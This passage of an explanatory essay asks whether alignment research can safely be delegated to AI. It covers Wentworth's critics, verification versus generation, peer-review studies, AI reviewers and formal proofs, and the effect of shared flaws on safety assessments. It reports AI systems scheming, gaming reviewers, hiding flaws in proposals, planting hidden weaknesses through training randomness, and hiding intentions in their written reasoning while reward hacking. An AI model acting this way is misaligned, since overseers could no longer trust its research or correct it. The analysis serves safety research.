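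Ignorance is also a matter of degree. Roger Dearnaley objected in the comments on Wentworth's essay that the client in the sketch knows nothing about the subject and won't listen, whereas people have spent their lives learning what makes people happy and have fields of research about it. He granted that they know less about how to build an AI that understands and values all this. That is a large exception, because it is much of what people would be delegating. Still, an experienced AI researcher reading a paper on detecting deception is in a far better position than the client who wanted seven perpendicular lines.

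Wentworth says that a client who understands more usually gets better results, even if their understanding is incomplete. The boss in his example would be more likely to catch the mistake after thinking about how alignment can fail without deception, though Wentworth doesn't expect the remaining chance of missing it to be comfortably low. But if partial knowledge helps, the second and fourth steps of his argument hold only to some degree. A client who recognises half the faults in a body of research, for example, can iterate on those.

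A commenter called Dalcy suggested that even ignorant clients could iterate by testing whether an AI can rediscover major scientific breakthroughs of the past. This resembles Clymer's test, which uses a year's withheld safety research. For example, developers could give the AI the problems that led Claude Shannon to information theory, the mathematical study of communication, and compare its answer with his. The judges would already know what a good answer looks like. Dalcy doubted that history offers enough such cases, and acknowledged that success on old problems might not carry over to new ones. The second concern matters here because people want the AI to solve alignment problems that nobody has solved yet.

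In a later review of the essay, Vanessa Kosoy raised a similar difficulty with training an AI to explain its answers in whatever way most helps its audience. Such training should reduce misunderstandings between expert and client, but people could confirm this only in areas where they can judge the answers, and would have to hope that it carried over to alignment. Her main criticism was that Wentworth neglects the principle that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. Hopes for delegation largely rest on that principle.

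### Would people working alone do better?

Wentworth's argument may also count against humans doing the research. Steven Byrnes objected, much as Leike had argued in 2022, that people who can't recognise a good idea about alignment are no better off doing the research themselves. In that case, Byrnes wrote, "both plans are doomed", which is no reason to choose the plan without AI. Byrnes still preferred human research, for other reasons.

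Wentworth's first answer was that people who choose to delegate usually want to avoid the hard problems of alignment and haven't tried to understand them in much depth. Holden Karnofsky said this didn't describe him. He wants people to do alignment research now, partly so that they will be better prepared to automate it later. He also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that if today's researchers would succeed given a lot more time, they are reasonably likely to succeed given many AI systems of roughly human ability. He acknowledged that this rule might fail if future research requires skills that today's best researchers lack, so that they can't assess it, or if some work is hard to divide among many AIs.

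Wentworth called Karnofsky a good role model and hoped more people would follow his example. In doing so, Wentworth conceded that his own answer to Byrnes doesn't apply to people who study the problem deeply before delegating.

Wentworth gave a better answer to DirectedEvolution, a commenter who had made much the same objection as Byrnes. The commenter argued that if people can reliably verify a solution, it hardly matters whether an AI or a person produced it, and if they can't, they can't trust a solution from either. Wentworth agreed that this is true at any given moment, but replied that people's expertise grows as they work on a problem, and so does the range of solutions they can verify.

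A researcher who has built several deception detectors and seen each of them fail knows where to look for the flaw in the next one. Someone who only reads an agent's finished reports gets less of that practice, although carefully reading and criticizing AI-written work would presumably teach them something too. Delegation could therefore slow people in learning to find flaws, which they need to do to check the agent's work.

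DirectedEvolution suggested that an AI could also help with checking by proposing ways to verify alignment, so that people would only need to judge the proposals. Wentworth replied by imagining that the client in the sketch is told to learn some geometry so that she can check the drawings. Instead, she hires someone to devise a way of checking them, and plans to check that method. But she is no better able to judge the method than the drawings, and would do better to draw some lines on paper herself.

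The commenter then made a more modest claim, that people could already delegate the parts of the work they know how to judge. For example, the judges of the contest for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI to report what it knows) could have assessed an AI's entry as they assessed everyone else's. Wentworth replied that he now saw the point. The two sides seem to agree on this, which leaves a good deal of room for delegation, though how much depends on what share of alignment research people can judge.

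Carlsmith gives another reason why people might be better at evaluating human research. He accepts that anyone who expects people to solve alignment without AI help must also expect them to recognise a solution. But people know more about their colleagues than what is in their papers. They often have good evidence that a colleague is mostly trying to do good research, rather than just flattering the reader or gaming the evaluation. Similar evidence about an AI system may be harder to get. A review that is thorough enough for a trusted colleague's paper could then be too weak for an identical paper by an AI.

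Another commenter on Wentworth's essay, aysja, thought the problem would get worse as systems became more capable, because a capable system could hide something in any part of a proposal that people can't measure or don't understand. Delegation would then need an AI clever enough to solve new scientific problems but not clever enough to deceive its overseers, and aysja wasn't sure such a system is possible.

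Researchers can still make mistakes when they try honestly, however. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, despite the lack of evidence for it. Bowkis and colleagues use this as an example of a whole field misjudging a question. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiment of 1887 and Albert Einstein's theory of 1905 forced physicists to give up the idea. Alignment researchers may not have that long to correct a mistake, since a wrong assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. This risk would exist even if people did all of the research.

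Byrnes's objection therefore succeeds against the simplest version of Wentworth's argument, because human ignorance alone is no reason to prefer human research. The case against delegation has to show that it is worse than people doing the research themselves, because people learn less when they do less of the work and know less about why an AI produced a particular result. These drawbacks have to be weighed against the time AI researchers could save, which is the main reason for delegating.

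### What Wentworth would have people do

The first of two remedies Wentworth considers is designing better interfaces. He tells a story, which he thinks is about the B-52 bomber, of pilots who kept accidentally retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, because its lever was next to an identical one for the wing flaps. Attaching a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever solved the problem. Similarly, a program could remind its users that a language model's answer is only the output of a network and may not correspond to reality.

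Wentworth thinks such changes could prevent many simple mistakes. But the designer of an interface has to know which mistakes users are likely to make. Somebody understood what the pilots were doing wrong before anyone added the wheel. In alignment, designing the interface would take an expert, or someone working closely with one.

He therefore prefers the other remedy, which is for delegators to become more expert themselves. He means expertise in aligning systems significantly smarter than people, not in techniques that most people expect to stop working once AI becomes reasonably intelligent. He advises researchers to work on the difficult parts of the problem so that they know what to ask when an AI offers to solve them. Ideally they would also understand enough to believe the AI if it said their request was impossible.

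The remedy has the same lack of feedback as the research it is meant to protect. Nobody can yet test ideas about aligning such systems on the systems themselves, and Wentworth expects that by the time people can, it will probably be too late. People who try to become experts could end up confident in a mistaken theory, with no way to find out. Wentworth acknowledges that their understanding will probably remain limited, but he still thinks it is the main constraint on delegation, and that a little progress on it is worth more than almost any amount of progress elsewhere.

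Wentworth's advice is compatible with delegation, and is close to what Karnofsky says he wants. But it counts against treating AI research as a substitute for human understanding. Leike hoped that an organisation could use computing power to make progress without first finding more researchers. On Wentworth's view, extra computing power would mostly produce more research for the same few people to judge, and their judgement would still limit progress.

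How cautiously a company proceeds also matters. Kosoy thinks delegation could be somewhat useful to developers who move one step at a time, think for a long time about the AI's proposals and have strong protection against deception. She says nobody currently knows how to build that protection. She can also easily imagine a reckless laboratory asking its own AI about alignment and then following the reckless plan it gets back. James Payor, another commenter, complained in 2023 that people with no solid ideas of their own about alignment were already using the prospect of delegation to justify building dangerous technology faster.

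A company that took Wentworth's advice would keep its own researchers working on the problems it planned to hand over, even where AI agents could do the work faster. It would also have to delegate only as much work as those researchers could judge.

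## Is checking research easier than producing it?

Supporters of delegation think checking research takes less time and skill than producing it, so a small team could supervise far more AI-written alignment research than it could carry out itself. Wentworth thinks checking is often no easier than producing, and that this may be true for properties on which survival depends.

### The case that checking is easier

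Solving a Sudoku means trying many numbers and ruling most of them out, but checking a finished grid only requires looking along each row, column and box. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei adds that a team needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea that checking is easier than producing. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, a completed grid shows that a Sudoku has a solution. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, but most computer scientists believe they do. If they do, some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

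Leike relied on the same claim when he proposed that AI systems produce many alignment ideas and people pick the best. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), he argued that the claim holds well beyond mathematics. Football spectators can see who is winning without being able to play well themselves, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers spend far less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working, but if they learned nothing from those assessments, they would promote and dismiss people almost at random. Leike concluded that people could speed up alignment research by spending their time on evaluation, even if AI systems were slightly worse than people at doing the research.

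He acknowledged that these examples don't prove the claim for alignment research and listed exceptions. Buyers can't tell whether a food supplement contains what its label lists without laboratory equipment, and poor supplements often flood the market. Checking may also become much harder when the producer wants to hide something. For example, an AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it.

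Jonathan Paulson made an everyday version of the argument in the comments on Wentworth's 2023 essay. Most white-collar work is delegated, and the people paying for it often couldn't do it themselves. No single person, including Tim Cook, then the head of Apple, could have designed an iPhone, yet iPhones work. Paulson expected AI researchers to treat an AI's idea about alignment like a paper from another laboratory. It might be irrelevant, wrong or even malicious, but it might also contain something they would have struggled to think of.

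Wentworth replied that such delegation usually succeeds for other reasons. Often the client could have done the work, is buying something standardised, or cares mainly about appearances. Another commenter answered that clients don't need expertise when success is as obvious as a moon landing, though few results in alignment research are that obvious.

In a footnote to her review of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Vanessa Kosoy wrote that if checking research were mostly no easier than producing it, marketplaces of ideas wouldn't work at all. Somebody who had fully solved alignment would have no better chance of convincing the relevant people than somebody with a wrong solution. She doesn't think the real world is like that.

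This is a good argument against the extreme view that people can't tell good ideas from bad ones. Scientists do tend to drop false theories and keep true ones, but they seldom do it by reading alone. They repeat experiments, build things that depend on the theory, and sometimes argue for decades. Their success shows that people can eventually recognise good research with help from such tests. It is weaker evidence that a reviewer can do so within a few weeks, before anyone has relied on the result.

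### The air conditioner

Wentworth thinks buyers routinely fail to notice serious defects even in simple products. In 2022 he gave the example of a portable air conditioner with an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 on Amazon. Its single hose blew hot air out of the window, so on a hot day warm outdoor air would leak into the home to replace it. A second hose avoids this by supplying outdoor air for the machine to heat and blow out again. None of the reviews Wentworth saw mentioned the problem, because customers felt cold air in front of the machine and were satisfied.

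Critics, including Paul Christiano, thought Wentworth had exaggerated the defect, so he tested his own single-hose air conditioner. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* describes the test, for which he built a second hose out of cardboard. He published a prediction beforehand that the second hose would increase the temperature difference between the room and the outdoors by at least 50%, and probably by about 100%. Christiano predicted 33–43%. The actual increase was 10% with the fan on low and 19% with the fan on high.

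But the measure turned out to be a bad one. Even with the machine off, the room was about 7°C cooler than the outdoors, perhaps because of cooler rooms next to it. Compared with leaving the machine off, the high setting lowered the room's temperature by 1.4°C with one hose and 2.8°C with two, so the second hose doubled the cooling, as Wentworth had expected. However, he chose this comparison after seeing the data, and told readers to be suspicious of it for that reason.

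Some readers disagreed, pointing out that the room was comfortable with either arrangement and that shops also sell two-hose machines to people who want them. Wentworth answered that a second hose would add at most about $20 to the price of a $300–500 machine, and that few people would refuse it if they understood the difference.

The episode partly supports Wentworth, because two careful people made wrong predictions on the agreed measure even though the physics was simple, and an experiment didn't settle the argument. It doesn't show that people are helpless when they delegate, because even the worse design cooled the room. It is also weak evidence about how often people would miss a fatal fault, since this fault only made the product work less well than it could.

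Wentworth nevertheless sees a general pattern. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he writes that if he researched a random object in his house, he would usually find that it was worse than it should be in ways he hadn't noticed. He thinks Christiano would consider this rare, and that this disagreement explains most of their differences about AI. One commenter reported the opposite, that learning more about a popular product mostly reveals clever features, though neither he nor Wentworth had made a systematic count.

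### Finding a fault and ruling faults out

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth also questions the argument from computer science. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is no surprise that checking is the easier part of them. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes running. Anyone can write a program that prints one word and stops, but no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will halt.

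A critic in the comments replied that people who delegate don't have to judge every possible submission. If a client asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one so close to six inches that checking it would take precise instruments, the client can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a client can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. Wentworth answered that this doesn't help against an adversary, who would look for a program that seems to halt but doesn't.

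He thinks checking is particularly hard when it has to cover every possibility. For example, someone can show that a program has a security hole by describing a working attack for others to try, but showing that it has no holes would require ruling out every possible attack. A working attack is the kind of short, checkable evidence that defines NP. In general, there may be no similarly short evidence that a program is secure.

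Most of the everyday examples involve confirming that something is present, such as a winning score or a phone that is comfortable to hold, while alignment research often has to establish that something is absent. If a reviewer thinks an agent tested its deception detector on the wrong kind of lies, they can explain the mistake, and colleagues can probably confirm it. But to approve the detector, the reviewer has to be satisfied that it has no serious flaws, including ones nobody has suggested.

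The same critic thought that AI could close much of this gap by finding flaws for people to confirm. He had looked at entries to a contest for programs with deliberately hidden flaws, and thought laypeople could recognise the flaws fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He asked for examples of flaws that people couldn't recognise even then. Wentworth said that such examples would be hard to notice, so not having seen any was only weak evidence that they were rare. Another commenter added that people would still have no reason to trust the AI when it said that no flaws were left.

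The critic also argued that delegation requires only a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud. Over many reports, that probability could be enough to expose an AI system that cheats often. It is much less reassuring when a company is about to deploy a powerful system based on a single finding, or when the fault is an honest mistake, which the threat of discovery would not have prevented.

Some of the dispute is about what the claim means. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, one reply objects that "easier than generation" doesn't mean "easy". Wentworth responds that a single property can make it unsafe to delegate a system's alignment, if people will die unless the system has that property and nobody can verify that it does. He therefore doesn't need to show that most properties are hard to check. Both points could be right. If a safety argument takes 10,000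 hours to write and 3,000 hours to check thoroughly, checking is easier, but a team that spends 30 hours on it could still miss a fatal mistake.

### What a reviewer's approval is worth

Even if checking research is easier than producing it, people may not be able to trust the research that passes. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 solutions to an alignment problem, and 50 are sound. If reviewers pass 90% of the sound proposals and 10% of the unsound ones, they will pass 45 sound proposals and 95 unsound ones.

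Now suppose that the developers have trained the systems on what reviewers approve of. In the discussion of Leike's essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a commenter warned that choosing strategies because they look promising to a reviewer also favours strategies that fool the reviewer. If 50% of the unsound proposals now pass, the result is much worse:

| Unsound proposals that reviewers pass | Sound proposals passed | Unsound proposals passed | Share of passed proposals that are sound |
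|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 50% | 45 | 475 | 9% |

The odds that a passed proposal is sound equal the odds before review multiplied by the ratio of the pass rate for sound proposals to the pass rate for unsound ones. The odds before review are 1 to 19. In the first case, the ratio is 90/10, or 9, so the odds become 9 to 19. In the second, it is 90/50, or 1.8, so they become 1.8 to 19. Review in the second case still raises the share of proposals that are sound from 5% to 9%, but a company that adopted a proposal that passed would probably be adopting an unsound one.

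The time people save by reviewing proposals instead of writing them doesn't affect this calculation. Producing more proposals of the same quality wouldn't help either, because the numbers of sound and unsound ones would rise together. If a second group of reviewers had the same pass rates and its mistakes were independent of the first group's, the share of approved proposals that are sound would rise from 32% to 81% in the first case and from 9% to 15% in the second. If both groups overlooked the same faults, the second review would add nothing.

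### How many errors do human reviewers find?

These percentages are invented, but researchers have planted errors in papers to measure how well reviewers catch them. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had already accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. On average, those who responded commented on two of the eight. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, made no real difference to how many they found.

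In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned 607 reviewers to a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training, and sent them three papers. Each paper contained nine major errors and five minor ones. Before training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. On the later papers they found 2.71 and 3.0, and the training had only small effects. The error they noticed most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, but fewer than 40% of the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection reported it.

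Leike also cited a test of peer review in his December 2022 essay. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached the same decision on 77% of these papers. Leike found this impressive because he estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total.

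The agreement rate is less impressive because both committees rejected most papers. Each accepted a little under a quarter, so two committees choosing at random would have agreed about 65% of the time. Each committee would have rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. The reviewers' judgements clearly contained some information, but agreement doesn't show that they were right, since two committees can accept the same bad paper if neither notices what is wrong with it.

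Reviewers in all of these studies had limited time, and journal reviewers usually can't rerun an experiment. A company reviewing research its safety depended on could assign several experts for weeks and give them the code and data. They would probably catch much more. But ordinary peer review takes little work partly because reviewers check so little of what could be wrong, so a more thorough review would lose some of the advantage that checking research has over producing it.

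### Tests of AI reviewers

AI systems have become better at finding errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers containing 91 known errors, and the best system found about 21% of them. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues at Google tested their own reviewing tool on 29 mathematical errors from the benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of these in a single pass, and the tool, which divides a paper among several AI agents and combines their reports, found 89.7%. The team used a subset of the errors and accepted any logically equivalent description, so the improvement since 2025 is smaller than the figures suggest.

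In one case, the single pass accepted a paper's false claim, but the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem. Google also let authors use an earlier version of the tool before submitting papers to two conferences. Of the 733 authors who answered a survey at ICML, a machine-learning conference, 35.4% said the tool had found a significant theoretical error that took them more than an hour to fix. However, only 64.8% said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

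Tests with planted errors gave similar results. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) inserted false claims, mathematical mistakes, faulty reasoning and experimental errors into papers from eight subject areas. The best AI reviewer found 71.6% of the errors, and six models together found 83.3%. When the researchers offered their reviewing tool to the public, users' complaints were mostly about false alarms and trivial comments.

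In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the authors reported only the results they liked. The system that caught 71 errors made 512 comments. Litvak didn't measure how many of its other comments were correct, and a person would have to go through them to find out.

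These systems found a much larger share of planted errors than the medical reviewers did, though the papers and errors differed and the medical reviewers wrote far fewer comments. AI systems also find problems in work that has already passed human review. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper across 2,500 published AI papers. More than half of these involved mathematics or formulas.

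The implications for alignment research are less clear, because a benchmark can include only errors that researchers planted or that someone later found. If a whole field relied on a mistaken way of testing for deception, the mistake would probably not be in any benchmark. The omissions in Litvak's experiment are a small version of this problem, because a reviewer had to notice that something was missing when nothing on the page pointed to it.

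### Formal proof

Mathematics offers the best case for checking work from an untrusted source. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author writes a theorem and its proof as code. A computer then checks that each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results, so a persuasive but invalid argument fails. People still have to check that the theorem as written in Lean means what they think it means, but they don't have to follow the proof, which may be hundreds of pages long.

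OpenAI has begun using this method on a large scale. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal model, each with a proof in Lean. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about three hours of intensive computing. Human referees would need far longer to check them all.

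About 42% of the main results had Lean versions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI had warned that results without a Lean version could contain mistakes. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Specialists still have to judge whether a result is new or important, which Lean can't show.

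One commenter on Wentworth's 2024 essay suggested requiring AI systems to prove that their alignment work is valid, and expected delegation to be safer for theory than for experiments. Requiring proofs would remove many opportunities for error. But a computer that checks a proof checks only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, not whether the assumptions hold.

The deception detector in the earlier example was built from lies that a model told on instruction. Suppose the AI agent also proves that the detector misses fewer than 1% of lies, assuming that a model's internal activity always differs in a certain measurable way when it lies. Lean confirms the proof, but the assumption may not hold for a model that deceives people on its own initiative. To find out, people would need experiments on trained models, and they would have to judge whether those experiments were any good.

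Some assumptions are hard even to state. Wentworth imagines an AI giving him a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He couldn't check it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly. A proof that an AI system will do what people want would also need a description of what they want, and a computer can't check whether that description is right.

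## Which alignment research gives usable feedback?

Few results in alignment research come with a proof that a computer can check, so researchers mostly learn that an idea is wrong when a test score gets worse, an experiment contradicts their prediction, or a colleague finds a flaw in the argument. Some of this feedback is much more reliable than the rest, so people may be able to safely delegate some kinds of alignment research to AI long before others.

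Carlsmith bases much of his optimism about delegation on this difference. He thinks people judge experimental work fairly well, and that it may be most of what they need at first. Bowkis and colleagues think even experiments depend on judgements that people tend to get wrong.

### Numbers, experiments and arguments

The easiest research to judge is what Carlsmith calls "number go up" research, where people only have to check whether a measurement improved. For example, the developers of a language model can track its cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. Some alignment research also works this way. A team can try to reduce how often a model hacks rewards, flatters its users or pretends to go along with its training, and then check whether the rate has fallen.

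Most science involves less definite questions, such as whether an experiment was well conducted, whether an interpretation fits the other data, and what to try next. Carlsmith calls this "normal science" and thinks people have a fairly good record of judging it, with clear progress and wide agreement among experts. He attributes this record to scientists testing their ideas against new data and using mathematics, which people check fairly reliably even without a computer. Fields where one of these is weak tend to have more trouble, such as neuroscience, where researchers have limited access to the brain, and economics, where they often can't run controlled experiments.

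He counts much of alignment research as normal science. In one of his examples, from 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied a model whose written reasoning didn't reflect how it reached its answer. They traced the internal steps it took to work backwards to a false answer, then altered the relevant parts of the model to test their explanation. In another, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too. Other researchers can dispute what such results mean, but each interpretation leads to further predictions that they can test.

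Carlsmith thinks alignment researchers are even better placed than most scientists. They can inspect and change any part of a model, repeat experiments at computer speed, and often use less computing power than capabilities researchers need. They could lose the advantage in computing power if the usual way of training models from scratch produced schemers, because testing alternatives would take much more of it.

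He also expects commercial pressure to help. Companies want AI systems that can do biology and other sciences, so they have to stop those systems from flattering their evaluators or cheating on tests. The methods they develop for this should carry over to experimental alignment research. But the companies might automate AI research first and turn to biology only when little time is left for alignment.

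Carlsmith's remaining category is conceptual research, where people can only think and argue about a question because no experiment or proof can settle it before they have to rely on the answer. His typical examples are philosophy and speculation about the far future. In alignment, he includes the first proposals for scalable oversight, attempts to define agency mathematically, and Nick Bostrom's early case for worrying about alignment, made in 2014. He also includes overall strategies and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

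Whether work counts as conceptual research depends on which tests are available, however much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made predictions that people could check, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. Work can also move between categories. Researchers could once only argue about whether a model might deceive its developers during training, but they can now run experiments on the question.

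People have a weaker record of judging conceptual research, and their disagreements can last a very long time. Carlsmith notes that philosophers often agree on which papers are good even when they disagree about the answers, which would help get good work out of an AI, but he still finds the level of disagreement worrying. Even so, he thought in 2025 that the best AI systems were already better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates, and he allows that conceptual work might be easier to automate because it doesn't require waiting for experiments.

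### When an experiment measures the wrong thing

A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary experiments depend on conceptual thinking too. The reader had looked up how quickly nerve cells reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between them, and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Somebody who trusted only experiments would repeat both measurements, get the same two figures and perhaps conclude that the answer depends on the method. The reader instead thought that one of the measurements relied on a false assumption, apparently that a neurotransmitter has been reabsorbed once it has left the gap between the cells.

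Repeating the experiment would never expose that assumption. The reader expected that some of Carlsmith's examples of experimental alignment research also failed to measure what their authors thought they measured, but didn't know which ones.

Carlsmith agreed that normal science involves a lot of conceptual thinking. He replied that once an AI or a person suggests that a measurement relies on a false assumption, scientists can usually design a test for it. He therefore classifies research by how people can check it rather than by the skills needed to produce it. His reply works for any suspicion that somebody raises, but not for an assumption that nobody notices.

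Another participant thought scientists get around this problem partly because a few of them are unusually good at working out the truth from indirect evidence. They then collect more and more direct evidence until the others have to agree, as happened with plate tectonics. Philosophers have no such evidence to collect, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can hire others who think the same way. If this is right, experiments often settle a question only some time after the best researchers have worked out the answer. People who delegate alignment research may have to decide before experiments settle the question, so they would need to know which researchers to believe.

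### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues classify individual tasks instead of whole areas of research, using a distinction Leike drew in 2024. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. Proving a theorem and coding an experiment are crisp tasks. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

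Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to specify exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people can easily recognise one. When a fuzzy task is hard to supervise, human judgement is systematically flawed, so people tend to make the same mistakes and adding more reviewers helps little.

AI systems already do well at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues don't find this very reassuring about tasks that people judge badly, because people can judge writing well enough to train a model on their feedback. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* adds that present systems oversell their work and gloss over problems mostly on larger and harder tasks.

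A single experiment can include both crisp tasks and hard-to-supervise ones. In the earlier deception detector example, writing the code was a crisp task, and anyone could recalculate the 95% success rate. Judging whether lies told on instruction resemble a model's own deception was hard to supervise. The project still counts as normal science under Carlsmith's definition, because a further experiment could have answered that question.

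Bowkis and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as AI systems improve. More capable agents will design more elaborate experiments, which take more work to judge. The systems under study will also have more ways to be misaligned, and people will have to test for each.

### Measuring alignment through proxies

Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want to improve. A participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that a company's revenue eventually reflects how capable its AI is, but people must rely on their own fallible judgement to tell how well aligned it is. The participant concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate, even if people work hard to automate alignment research. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible.

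A direct test of alignment would be to put an advanced system where it could cause serious harm and watch what it did. Nobody can do that safely, so researchers have to rely on proxies, according to Bowkis and colleagues. Researchers can test a model's honesty, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, or try a method on weaker models and on models with planted faults. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply about the system people will use.

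This limits what people can learn even from "number go up" research. One of Carlsmith's examples shows how a proxy can mislead. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model learned to hide those intentions and kept hacking rewards, so anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the training had worked.

The example also supports Carlsmith, because the researchers discovered the problem by experiment. They could do so because they had a second way to detect reward hacking, by looking at how the model did its tasks. If a highly capable system were scheming, researchers might have no second measurement they could trust.

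Safety researchers can experiment only on today's models, which are proxies for future ones. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* expects AI to have radically transformed the world by the time safety research matters most.

So far, people have designed the measures that AI research agents try to score well on. Bowkis and colleagues think that once agents design the measures, people may find flaws in them harder to spot, and a flawed measure could distort every later study that relies on it.

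### Why mistakes may not be corrected in time

Science has progressed even though scientists have often been wrong about difficult questions. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this progress to iteration, which works well in fields such as physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology, where they are hard to confirm. A whole field can also become less reliable for a time. Researchers might not be able to tell whether most alignment research at a given time is right or wrong.

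In many fields this does limited damage, because few people act on a finding before others have tested it. But in alignment, a company may have to decide whether to deploy its next AI system based on the overall safety assessment, which is its estimate of how likely the system is to be scheming. The assessment could be a formal safety case, a risk report, a collection of experiments or one person's judgement. It could even be implicit in a survey of research staff, like the one Anthropic reported with Claude Opus 4.6.

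A good assessment also has to be calibrated. If assessors give many systems a 1% chance of scheming, about 1% of those systems should turn out to be schemers. Weather forecasters can check their calibration because they make a forecast every day and soon learn whether it rained. An AI company makes far fewer deployment decisions and might never learn that it had deployed a schemer.

If the assessment is too optimistic, the company may act on it before anyone discovers the mistake. Carlsmith notes that developers can try again after a failed training run but may not get another chance after relying on a flawed safety case. In *UK AISI Control* (2026), Charlie Griffin calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" and thinks they may make alignment research harder to automate than capabilities research.

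*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* also says that nobody can safely test alignment techniques on a superintelligence, but argues that safety research isn't drastically different from research in other fields. People can approve a bridge without waiting for one to collapse because they have long experience with similar bridges. A new AI system, however, may have abilities that no earlier system had.

### Ten reassuring studies

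People can also reach the wrong conclusion by combining good studies badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that has written ten papers, each giving evidence that the agent's successor isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, they are very reassuring together. But all ten might assume the persona selection model, a theory that an AI assistant behaves like a human-like character it has learned to play. If the theory doesn't apply to the successor, all ten papers could be wrong.

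The original example has no numbers, but invented ones show how much it matters. Suppose each study gives a reassuring result with probability 0.9 if the system is safe and 0.3 if it is scheming, and the assessors initially think the two are equally likely. Each reassuring result is three times as likely if the system is safe, so ten independent ones are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as likely. After seeing all ten, the assessors should put the chance that the system is scheming at about 1 in 59,000.

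Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies share a flaw that makes them reassuring regardless. The probability of getting ten reassuring results is then:

- 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 0.414, if the system is safe
- 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 0.100, if the system is scheming

The probability that the system is scheming is therefore 0.100 ÷ (0.414 + 0.100), or about 19%. This is more than 11,000 times the figure for independent studies, even though the results are the same. A schemer would almost never pass ten sound studies, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the studies share a flaw.

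Running more studies with the same possible flaw doesn't solve the problem:

| Number of studies, all reassuring | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if there is a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 29% |
| 4 | 1 in 82 | 13% |
| 10 | 1 in 59,000 | 19% |
| 20 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 32% |

After the fourth study, each additional reassuring result raises the probability of scheming. Even a safe system should fail about one sound study in ten, so twenty passes in a row suggest that the studies are flawed. In this example, the assessors should be happier if one of the ten studies gives an alarming result. Flawed studies would all be reassuring, so an alarming result would rule out the flaw and lower the probability of scheming to about 1 in 2,800.

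It therefore makes sense to check whether the tests flag model organisms of deception, although this would not reveal every shared flaw.

The result also depends heavily on the 10% chance of a shared flaw, which in practice would be a guess. If that chance were 1%, ten reassuring studies would leave about a 2.7% chance of scheming. The assessors would learn more from checking whether the studies share a flaw than from running another similar study.

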